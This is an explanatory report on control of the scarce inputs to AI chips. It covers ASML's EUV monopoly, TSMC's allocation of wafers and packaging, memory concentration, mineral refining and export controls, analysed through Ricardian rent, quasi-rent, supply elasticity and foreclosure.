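# Control of, and conflict over, the scarce inputs to AI chips

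## What a bottleneck input is, and why it matters whether it can be expanded

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors called AI chips or accelerators. Making one takes many steps, and at several of them only one, two or three companies in the world can do the work. A *bottleneck input* is one that production requires, that has few suppliers, and that nobody can quickly replace or expand. Examples include the machines that print the finest circuits, the most advanced chip factories, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and a few refined metals and gases.

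A company that controls a bottleneck input can earn high profits and influence which customers are supplied first. A government can use such control to cut off a rival. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and since 2023 China has restricted exports of several metals that chipmakers need. The outcome of such a conflict depends largely on whether others can make more of the input, and how soon. Long before chips existed, economists distinguished inputs whose supply is nearly fixed, such as farmland, from those whose supply can be expanded, such as factories.

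### From design to finished accelerator

The American company NVIDIA designs the B300 accelerator and contracts out the rest of the work, from fabrication to final testing. NVIDIA describes this "fabless" strategy in its annual report for fiscal 2026. American companies do most of the world's AI chip design, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). NVIDIA leads, and AMD and Broadcom are the other large designers.

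The design then goes to a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. NVIDIA uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. The foundry works on *wafers*, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips, and the industry counts fabrication capacity in wafers per month. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (*EUV lithography*), and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. Coarser layers need only *immersion DUV lithography*, an older method that shines 193-nanometre deep-ultraviolet light through a layer of water. The newest generations of manufacturing process, the *leading-edge nodes*, are called 3 nm and 2 nm in 2026. A plant that can run them costs tens of billions of dollars, and Carpinelli and colleagues give at least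 as much weight to the know-how needed to get enough working chips from each wafer.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. The B300 therefore carries 288 gigabytes of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made of vertical stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make all HBM. The last difficult step is connecting the memory to the processor. *CoWoS*, TSMC's advanced packaging method, places them side by side on a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than ordinary packaging allows. Packaging was once considered a low-technology finishing step, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that it now helps determine how many usable systems a maker gets out of several expensive chips. Contractors such as Hon Hai,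 Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the product.

The supply chain can deliver only as many accelerators as its tightest step allows, and which step is tightest changes over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component the four leading American designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) consumed. Packaging was the constraint from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the constraint during 2025. Processor wafers were less of a limit throughout, because the four used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Wafers will probably become a tighter limit as NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process and raises AI's share of those wafers.

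### Rent, quasi-rent and time

Scarce inputs earn *rent*, which means income above what is needed to keep the input in supply. The English economist David Ricardo gave the classic account, using farmland, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Suppose three grades of land yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. Once a growing population forces farmers onto land that yields 90, the owner of the best land can charge 10 quarters, since a farmer does equally well paying 10 for the best land or nothing for the second grade. When farmers start using the land that yields 80, the rent on the best land rises to 20, without any effort by its owner. Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high", and not the other way round. If every landlord gave up the rent, farmers would keep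 it and bread would cost the same. The same holds for a chip input in fixed supply. If a supplier charged less than the market would bear, the customers who got the input would gain, but no more chips would be made.

Machines are different because people can build more of them. Alfred Marshall illustrated this in *Principles of Economics* (1890) with an imaginary shower of meteoric stones harder than diamonds. If a few thousand fall in one place and no more can be found, their owners earn a true rent, which depends only on how much others want the stones. If the stones are scattered over the earth, people search for them until the expected find just covers the cost of searching. If they are brittle and an endless supply is easy to reach, their price stays close to the cost of fetching them. Between these extremes, a rise in demand can lift the owners' income well above cost until new supply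 arrives. Marshall called this income *quasi-rent*. He thought rent and ordinary profit differ only in degree, and the same income can be rent over one year and a normal return on investment over twenty.

*Supply elasticity* measures this as the percentage change in the quantity supplied for a one percent change in price over a stated period. The figure means little without the period. In an invented example, the price of an input rises by 50 percent and stays there. If output is 5 percent higher after one year, 50 percent higher after three and 150 percent higher after ten, the elasticity is 0.1 over one year, 1 over three years and 3 over ten. The one-year figure is rarely exactly zero, because owners can work what they have harder. Marshall's manufacturers run their stones in double and triple shifts, getting less from each extra hour.

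The time it takes to expand supply varies widely among chip inputs. Packaging went from severely short to tight in about a year. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage that began in 2025 to last through 2027. A new mine takes four to five years to build even at a known deposit, and a decade or more from discovery to first output. These times don't measure the elasticity of supply, because some of the new capacity would have come without any price rise.

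How buyers compete for an input depends on how long it takes to expand its supply. If 100 units are produced each year and nobody can make more, a buyer that raises its purchases from 40 to 50 leaves 50 for everyone else instead of 60. Marshall observed that anyone who bought the stones in his example "would take them from other producers". The money buyers spend competing for such an input mostly goes to its owner. The market for processor wafers in 2024 and 2025 worked somewhat like this, since AI firms could get more wafers at the expense of phone makers without waiting for a new plant.

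When the input can expand, it is better to get new capacity built before rivals do. The supplier that builds first collects the quasi-rent until the others catch up, and the customer that pays for the new line gets first claim on its output. But building is risky. Marshall describes how an industry with too much plant may run for a year or more earning little beyond its running costs, and a supplier that remembers such a year will hesitate to build after a single good one. Buyers have therefore begun to share the risk. NVIDIA tells investors that it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure future capacity. The *long-term agreement*, a multi-year contract that reserves part of a supplier's output for one customer, shares the risk on a larger scale.

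### How concentrated the chain is

Economists usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. Squaring gives large suppliers disproportionate weight. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with many tiny suppliers scores close to zero. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix held 57 percent of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market, Samsung 22 and Micron 21. The index is then 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the same score that about 2.4 equal-sized firms would produce (10,000 divided by 4,174).

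Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this one measure to the whole chain, from the AI models people use down to the metals in the hardware. These are the main values, as of July 2026:

| Step or material | Shares of | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | firms | 19% | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | firms | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | firms | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 |
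| High-bandwidth memory | firms | about 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | firms | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| EUV lithography machines | firms | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | countries | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | countries | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | countries | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | countries | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

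Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration is modest among AI models and cloud providers, the focus of public debate about AI monopolies, but severe among the physical inputs. Competition law can do little about the physical inputs, because a merger review cannot create a second maker of EUV machines or reach a refinery in another country. That leaves export controls and subsidies as the workable tools.

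The broad pattern is convincing, but the individual numbers need care, and some are already out of date. Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix at 50 percent, Samsung at 33 and Micron at 18 in the second quarter of 2026, which lowers the memory index to about 3,900, from about 4,760 a year earlier. Akimitsu's figure of 92 percent for Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication comes from a 2021 source. The figure for models is based on a single platform that routes users' requests to different providers.

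A bigger difficulty is that the index is sometimes calculated by firm and sometimes by country. Among developers of frontier models, it was around 490 in 2025 when Akimitsu counted by firm, but it passed 5,500 in 2026 when the count was by country, since nearly all the firms are American or Chinese. Packaging and rare earths therefore have identical scores for different reasons, because packaging is concentrated in one company and rare earths in one country. The index also doesn't rise steadily towards the raw materials. Copper mining, at 1,206, is less concentrated than cloud computing.

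Akimitsu concedes, following the economist Carl Shapiro, that a high share does not prove market power. A dominant supplier cannot charge much if others could easily enter, or if its customer is strong enough to push back. Entry matters most for a bottleneck input, and the index alone does not measure it, so Akimitsu also compares mineral deposits with refineries. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves and processes 93 percent of the graphite. It has 1.3 percent of cobalt reserves and refines 79 percent of the cobalt. For every mineral with reported reserves, the ore is more widely spread than the mining, and where refining figures exist, refining is the most concentrated stage. Since these concentrations come from what people have built, alternatives could in principle be built elsewhere.

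In practice they mostly have not, for commercial rather than geological reasons. A newcomer needs a secure supply of ore and committed buyers before it can finance a refinery, and the established refiner can cut its price until the newcomer fails. Akimitsu proposes a guaranteed buyer or a price floor. An input can therefore be technically easy but commercially hard to expand, and a measured elasticity would reflect both.

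### Harm through price and harm through lost supply

Concentration matters to a chip buyer in one of two ways, through what the input costs or through whether it arrives. Which of them dominates depends on the input's *cost share*, the part of a product's unit cost that goes on it. Let C be the unit cost of an accelerator, p the price of the input and x the amount of it in each accelerator. The cost share is θ = px/C. If the price rises by Δp and nothing else changes, the unit cost rises by xΔp. Dividing by C gives

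ΔC/C = (px/C) × (Δp/p) = θ × (Δp/p)

When an input's price rises by some percentage, the product's cost rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If the maker can use less of the input, a large price rise increases the product's cost by somewhat less than this.

A hypothetical accelerator costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000. It contains $10 worth of a rare metal, 0.1 percent of the cost, and $6,000 worth of memory, 60 percent. Doubling the metal's price raises the cost to $10,010, while doubling the memory's price raises it to $16,000. The maker may not notice the first increase, but the second can ruin a product plan.

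Loss of supply reverses the ranking, or at least evens it out. If the maker planned 1,000 accelerators but can get only half the metal, with no substitute, it makes 500 and loses $10 million of margin for lack of $5,000 worth of material. Getting only half the memory would reduce output by the same amount. This is why Akimitsu concludes that the danger from the minerals in chips comes from their availability and hardly at all from their price.

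The cost share is small only while supply is flowing. In the example, a maker would pay up to $20,010 for the $10 of metal rather than leave an accelerator unmade, and at that price the metal would be two thirds of the unit cost. A severe shortage can therefore make a trivial input expensive, provided the owner is willing to sell. The conclusion does not carry over from minerals to memory. Epoch AI puts HBM at about two thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, up from half at the start of 2024. At that share, a 30 percent rise in memory prices adds about 20 percent to the component bill.

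### Shutting others out

Economists call it *foreclosure* when a company uses its control of one market to hold back rivals in another. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) defines an essential input as one that users who are denied access "cannot cheaply duplicate", which is in effect a bottleneck defined with an emphasis on cost. It distinguishes complete foreclosure, such as a flat refusal to sell, from partial foreclosure, in which the owner favours some customers over others. An early American case, in 1912, concerned a group of railway companies that owned a railway bridge over the Mississippi at St Louis and kept competitors off it. The owner of a bottleneck can also foreclose rivals by buying one of its customers, signing exclusive contracts, or setting prices and discounts that only a favoured few can accept.

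Rey and Tirole argue that a monopolist may supply only one customer, rather than charge everyone a high price, because it cannot otherwise commit to limiting its sales. Suppose the owner of the input sells to one customer at a price that makes sense only if that customer has the final market to itself. Once it has been paid, the owner gains by selling to a second customer as well. The first customer expects this and refuses to pay the high price, so the owner earns less than the monopoly profit. An exclusive contract, or a merger with the customer, removes the owner's incentive to make the second sale and restores the profit.

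In a shortage, foreclosure is hard to distinguish from rationing. A foundry with no spare capacity may serve its largest customer first without meaning to hurt anyone, but small firms have to wait either way. Long contracts make the distinction even harder. Rey and Tirole mention a 65-year contract that gave all of the Channel Tunnel's railway capacity to British Rail and the French operator SNCF. The European Commission let the contract stand but asked that a quarter of each operator's capacity go to newcomers. Whether a long-term agreement for memory or packaging excludes rivals similarly depends on how much of total output it covers and how soon output will grow.

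Governments can shut others out too, usually for reasons other than profit. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global economic networks tend to gather around a few hubs, because of economies of scale and because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can turn it to other purposes. The state can limit or penalise others' use of the hub (the *chokepoint effect*) or collect information from what passes through it (the *panopticon effect*). In the paper's two cases, the United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for international payments. On the internet, the United States could gather information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries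 off.

The theory fits some chip inputs better than others. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities with many suppliers, and they treat one country's reliance on another for a good without substitutes as an older and separate kind of power. Reliance on a single country for a refined metal is arguably an example of that older kind. In the history of the chip industry that follows, *chokepoint* is used slightly more broadly to mean a bottleneck input whose supply a government can cut off, whether or not it is the hub of a network.

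NVIDIA profits from its chips, but the American government can cut off their supply. In April 2025 the government required a licence for sales to China of the H20, one of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge on excess stock and purchase commitments. A later licence, for small numbers of the more powerful H200, requires the chips to be inspected in the United States before they go to the customer, so the officials who control the exports also see what is being shipped. NVIDIA says its exclusion from China has helped competitors build up their own customers and developers. It has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism is the one Marshall described, in which buyers who lose a supply pay someone to create another.

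Three questions therefore apply to each input. Who controls it, a company or a government with authority over that company? What does that control give them, whether profit, the choice of customers or the power to cut off supply? How fast could anyone else supply the same thing? The third answer usually depends on the first two, because a very high price and an export ban both reward whoever builds a substitute.

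## ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines

TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron all print their most advanced chips with EUV machines from ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, and none of them can buy one elsewhere. ASML earns a lot from this position, though its profit margin is lower than those of some of its customers.

### How the machine prints a pattern

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and steers its light with mirrors, where older machines use lenses. No ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the machine makes its light from tin.

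A nozzle shoots out tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, each a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and an infrared laser hits each one in flight. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes three hits in quick succession. The first two spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third heats it enough that it gives off EUV light. A curved mirror gathers the light and sends it into the optics.

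Each mirror consists of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another. The best mirrors still reflect only about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent (0.7¹¹) remains after eleven reflections. This loss makes the power of the source very important, because each exposure takes longer when less light reaches the wafer.

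The light bounces off the *mask*, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip at four times its final size. More mirrors shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which is coated with a light-sensitive chemical called *photoresist*. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the beam scans a rectangle of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts to the next rectangle, and the scan repeats dozens of times. Other machines develop the resist, etch the pattern into the material below and lay down new material. Then the wafer returns for the next layer.

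According to Patel, a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, about 20 of them with EUV, and lithography makes up roughly 30 percent of the cost of an advanced logic chip. Each layer has to line up with the one beneath it to within about 3 nanometres. Errors from the machine's parts add up, so most of the moving parts need to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

### How fine a line it can print

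A simple formula gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength. The *numerical aperture*, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the resist and the way the light falls on the mask, and for evenly spaced lines it cannot go below 0.25. With k₁ at a practical 0.3, the three kinds of machine compare as follows:

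| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 42.9 nm |
| EUV (low-NA) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12.3 nm |
| EUV (high-NA) | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light in older immersion machines, but EUV machines print features only about 3.5 times smaller because they focus a much narrower cone of light. Immersion machines can use a very wide cone because the light passes through a layer of water, whereas EUV machines use mirrors in a vacuum. High-NA machines, ASML's newest type, use larger mirrors to widen the cone and recover part of the lost resolution.

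Chipmakers can print finer lines than the formula allows by splitting one layer over several exposures, but this adds steps, lowers output and creates more chances for misalignment. ASML (2026) gives some sense of the extra work, reporting in a first-quarter interview that customers testing high-NA machines cut certain layers from three masks to one and from about 100 process steps to 10. ASML has an interest in selling those machines, and its customers differ on how soon they are worth buying. Intel already uses them in production, Samsung plans to follow in 2028, and TSMC does not plan to until 2030 or 2031.

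### Why there is only one supplier

Researchers in Japan and the United States began printing patterns with EUV light in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel organised a consortium that paid American national laboratories to develop the technology further. American officials were unwilling to share the results with Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that then led the lithography market, but they let ASML join. Nikon later built an experimental EUV machine, and Canon also worked on the technology, but both gave up before they had a product to sell.

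ASML kept going for longer, partly with its customers' money. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of the company for €3.85 billion and to put a further €1.38 billion into its research. By then the machine partly worked. Patel estimates that it took another five to seven years to go from a working tool to mass production, because the early machines were not accurate or reliable enough for a factory, and volume production began only around 2020. A competitor starting today would have to go through a similar period without sales, with ASML already established.

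A newcomer would also need partners. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the laser that hits the tin, and nobody else makes either to the required standard. ASML bought Cymer, the San Diego company that builds the light source, in 2013, and agreed in 2016 to buy just under a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. The 2016 deal was meant to pay for the high-NA mirrors, but it also gives ASML a say in the firm a newcomer would most want to buy from. ASML could use that influence to deny a rival access to the optics, which Rey and Tirole call foreclosure, though no newcomer has yet come close enough to test this.

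Part of ASML's advantage over rivals is practical experience that its blueprints don't record. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer on several planes and reassembles it, which takes many months. Its engineers then stay to tune and repair it. They have learned how the machines fail by watching them run in customers' factories, where Patel estimates that about 250 to 300 were in use in early 2026. A rival with equally good blueprints would lack that experience, and few chipmakers would risk a production line to provide it.

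### What the monopoly earns

ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.66 billion, 55 percent more than a year earlier, and its net profit was €4.96 billion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) attributes about €510 million of the profit to a revaluation of ASML's stake in Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. ASML expects sales of €44 to 45 billion for the whole year, up from €32.7 billion in 2025 and above its April forecast of €36 to 40 billion.

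The 17 EUV machines sold in the quarter brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million ($270 million) each. Patel puts the price higher, at $300 million to $400 million, and recalls that early models cost $150 million. The rest of ASML's revenue came from older types of machine (€4.3 billion) and from service and upgrades (€3.3 billion).

ASML's operating margin is lower than those of its customers TSMC and SK hynix. Operating margin is the share of sales left after the costs of running the business but before tax and investment gains. ASML's was 44.4 percent in the third quarter, up from 32.8 percent a year before, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook; Warns About Supply Constraints* (2026). In the same three months TSMC's was 58.7 percent, according to ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026), and SK hynix (2026) reported 80 percent.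 NVIDIA, further down the supply chain, had sales of $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, nearly nine times ASML's.

ASML earns less than the firms that buy its EUV machines, even though the machines are indispensable and no one else sells them. This is partly because ASML has a monopoly on only about 35 percent of what it sells. Nikon and Canon still compete with it to sell some of the older machines. ASML also buys much of each EUV machine from other firms, and suppliers such as Zeiss, which are just as hard to replace, receive part of the price.

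Shortages affect ASML's profits more slowly than those of memory makers. Memory makers can raise prices within months when their product runs short, so their profits rise almost at once. This extra profit is Marshall's quasi-rent, and it can vanish just as quickly, as it had by 2023, when SK Hynix made an operating loss. ASML fills orders placed a year or more ahead, at prices it agreed earlier. It has now negotiated higher prices with its main customers, based on how much more a new machine can do. The increases will begin to have an effect in 2027 and will have their full effect from 2028.

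But ASML has mostly chosen not to charge what it could. Patel calls it "one of the most generous companies in the world" and says it has never raised prices by more than it improved the machine. He estimates that it takes about $1.2 billion of EUV machines to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre, which costs about $50 billion. That is 2.4 percent of the cost, but the machines can make another gigawatt of chips each year, so over ten years of use their share is about a quarter of one percent. Doubling the price of an EUV machine would therefore add about that much to the cost of a data centre. At 65 machines a year, it would bring ASML roughly another €16 billion a year.

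The resistance of its direct customers probably explains ASML's restraint, since buyers at the far end of the chain would hardly notice such a price rise. ASML has only about five large customers. They paid for part of the development, and ASML needs them to commit to each new generation years before it works. A customer that feels exploited can put off adopting high-NA machines or use more exposures on older ones. High prices would also reward anyone trying to build an alternative and might draw government attention. Whatever ASML's motive, the money it forgoes stays with companies further down the chain, chiefly chipmakers and chip designers, just as Ricardo's farmers keep the rent when a landlord gives it up.

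### From machines to gigawatts

The best-known estimate of how much AI computing ASML's machines can support comes from Patel's interview. He says that building one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with NVIDIA's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks factories and equipment orders and sells the data, and he does not show how he reached these numbers. Both facts matter when reading other people's versions of the calculation.

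Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Patel estimates that all the wafers together need about 2 million. The other 176,000 wafers therefore account for about 0.9 million passes, or about five each, so memory takes up nearly half the EUV work even though each memory wafer needs few passes.

He then assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. In a year that comes to

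75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes

and 2 million divided by 590,000 is 3.4, which he rounds to 3.5 machines per gigawatt per year.

On this basis, the 65 or so low-NA machines ASML plans to make in 2026 would add enough capacity for roughly 19 gigawatts of chips a year. The 85 implied for 2027 would add 24 gigawatts, and the 110 for 2028 would add 31. Since the machines last a decade or so, the total in use matters more than a single year's output. Patel expects about 700 in use by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made nothing but AI chips. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by then, or 52 a year, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

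The weak point is the 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current model at 230, three times as many. The rating assumes a fairly low dose of light, and the finest layers often need considerably more, which slows the machine down. Older machines are slower as well, and a working factory never keeps every machine at full speed. These things could plausibly account for most of the gap, but Patel does not explain his figure and the result depends heavily on it:

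| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt per year | Gigawatts per year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | about 210 |
| 150 | 1.7 | about 410 |
| 230 (ASML's rating) | 1.1 | about 630 |

A range of 200 to 600 gigawatts is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. The true ceiling is probably nearer the lower end, given the doses that 3 nm chips need, but it will rise as the machines get faster. Patel says he left speed improvements out of his calculation for simplicity, but they are considerable. ASML's next model will process 260 wafers an hour, and a 1,000-watt light source, which the company demonstrated early in 2026, should allow 330 by 2031.

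Even by the low estimate, EUV machines do not seem to be limiting AI in 2026. The 250 to 300 machines in use at the start of the year could make chips for 70 to 85 gigawatts a year at the speed Patel assumes, while he expects about 20 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States this year. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers use much of the remaining capacity. Patel thinks the machines will become the main constraint only in 2028 or 2029, and that memory and factory space will be the main constraints before then.

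### How fast output can grow

Patel argued in March 2026 that ASML could not expand quickly. He expected it to make about 70 machines that year, 80 the next, and a little over 100 a year by 2030. ASML shipped 44 low-NA machines in 2025, and in April 2026 it was aiming for at least 60 that year and at least 80 in 2027. By July ASML (2026) was planning 65 for 2026 and 30 percent more for 2027, and was studying another 30 percent for 2028. The 2028 increase would take ASML past Patel's 2030 figure two years early. That increase is still under study, but in October the company said it was looking for ways to exceed it.

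Demand explains the change. In its second-quarter interview, ASML (2026) said it already had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028. Chipmakers were ordering early because their own customers had signed long-term agreements. By October some were asking to order for 2029 and 2030, and ASML conceded that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand. Its customers now include Elon Musk's Terafab, a new chipmaker. Chinese chipmakers are barred from buying EUV machines, but their purchases of older models still make up about a fifth of ASML's sales.

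Going from 44 machines to 110 in three years would be a 150 percent increase, which is fast for such a complicated product. But this increase can't be used to calculate a supply elasticity in the usual sense, because ASML is responding to the length of its order book and prices have hardly moved yet.

Several things limit how fast ASML can build the machines. The light source comes from San Diego, the mask stage from Connecticut, and the wafer stage and optics from Europe, and each of these four main parts has its own long chain of suppliers. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per machine, so Zeiss needs to make only about a thousand a year, and its methods are closer to craft than to mass production. A flaw in a mirror's thin layers or curvature can ruin it. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and it takes years to train more.

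Suppliers have also been reluctant to believe the forecasts. According to Patel, each company in the supply chain builds slightly less than its customers ask for, so the shortfall grows with each step away from the AI developers. He regards this as a failure to understand AI. Marshall would also expect it of firms that were left with idle capacity in earlier gluts.

The last constraint is space. ASML broke ground on a large expansion in Eindhoven in September 2026, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that the first phase will not be ready until 2029. Until then ASML will rely partly on raising the output of machines its customers already own. Many of its upgrades are mostly software, take little machine time to install and raise output immediately. They are probably the part of the supply that can grow most easily, and they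 sell well. Income from service and upgrades in the third quarter was about €400 million above the company's forecast.

### Other light sources and other machines

A few companies outside China are trying to improve on the tin-droplet source or to do without EUV machines. xLight, an American start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to replace the tin with a free-electron laser, a particle accelerator that makes light by sending electrons past rows of magnets. One accelerator could supply several machines with more light than tin provides. In December 2025 the American government agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in a prototype. xLight intends its source to work with ASML's machines, so even if it succeeds, ASML would keep its monopoly on the rest of the machine, and the new source would not increase the supply of mirrors.

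Substrate, a San Francisco company, uses a particle accelerator to make X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light, and plans to run its own chip factories. In October 2025 it raised $100 million and published images of features about 12 nanometres wide. That matches the resolution of a low-NA EUV machine, but ASML had reached roughly the same stage, with good laboratory images, more than a decade before its machines entered mass production. Substrate had not yet shown that it could align dozens of layers on one wafer or print wafers at a commercial speed.

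Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, launched in 2023, that presses the pattern into the resist like a stamp and can make lines 14 nanometres wide without EUV light. Because the stamp touches the wafer, it wears out and can leave defects, which has made chipmakers cautious about using it for complex processors. Others have tried writing the pattern directly with beams of electrons, which gives very fine detail but is slow. The Dutch firm Mapper Lithography worked on that idea for 18 years and went bankrupt in 2018. ASML bought its patents and offered jobs to its engineers.

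## TSMC and the allocation of advanced wafers and packaging

Chipmakers wait for ASML's machines, and their customers wait for production capacity. The longest queue is at TSMC, which makes roughly 90 percent of the world's processor wafers at 5 nm and below and packages most AI accelerators. It made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to company figures on SemiWiki. Its largest customers want more advanced capacity than it has, so it must decide how much each gets.

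### How a foundry divides its output

A chip designer works with the foundry for years before it needs any wafers. It chooses a manufacturing process, designs the chip to that process's rules and hands over the finished design, a step called *tape-out*. During this time it also forecasts how many wafers it will want each quarter. The foundry adds up its customers' forecasts, compares the total with the capacity of the plants it has or can build, and tells each customer how many wafers to expect.

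In a shortage, customers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a foundry can make 100 wafers, two customers need 80 each, and the foundry divides its output in proportion to orders. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 while the other orders 80, the first gets 67. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, but orders now total 320 wafers when the real need is 160. A foundry that built enough plants to fill those orders would have twice the capacity its customers need.

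On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company plans capacity with its customers and with their customers, such as cloud companies. TSMC also sends its own staff to check how far American data centres have got and whether they have power, because an order for accelerators may disappear if there is no building to put them in.

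Customers can also make their forecasts more believable by reserving capacity with orders they cannot cancel or with advance payments, as NVIDIA and AMD did during the chip shortage of 2021. The terms are private. TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it does not need deposits to fund construction, and their main use is to show that the customer is serious. A customer that wants more than its allocation may also have to pay a premium. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, citing the research firm TrendForce, reports that such premiums could raise some customers' costs by as much as 25 percent in 2027.

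Allocations also shift between customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NVIDIA and Apple still dominated both advanced wafers and packaging, but Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had received more 3 nm capacity after it taped out more AI chips. TSMC publishes no rule for allocating capacity. A small designer with a good chip but no record of large orders probably waits longest, even if nobody at TSMC intends this.

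### Why TSMC does not simply raise the price

TSMC would have to raise its prices a long way to eliminate its excess orders, because wafers and packaging are a small part of what an AI chip costs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the four large American designers' spending on components at $52.1 billion in 2025, including $7.0 billion on processor wafers and $8.3 billion on packaging. Most of the rest went on memory. Doubling the price of packaging would have added 16 percent to the component bill, and doubling the price of wafers 13 percent. The designers' chips sell for several times the cost of their parts, so they would hardly have ordered fewer. Makers of phones and PCs would have dropped out first.

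Shareholders asked Wei in June 2026 whether TSMC could charge more. He said he would like to, but ruled out sudden jumps like those in the memory market. He envied the memory makers' 80 percent gross margins but "would never do that", according to The Standard's *TSMC working hard to meet chip demand, would 'like' to hike prices*. TheStreet's *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals* (2026) reports that prices of ordinary memory chips rose about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

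Ordinary memory is largely a standard product, so a buyer who dislikes one maker's price can switch to another without much redesign. A processor is designed for a particular foundry, and moving it to Samsung or Intel means redoing much of the design, which can take a year or more. TSMC therefore has great power over customers once they commit, and they commit only because they trust it not to use that power. A sudden price rise in 2026 would bring in money quickly but might send the designs for 2029 to other foundries. It would also drive away customers that TSMC will need if AI orders fall. Smartphones still brought in 21 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

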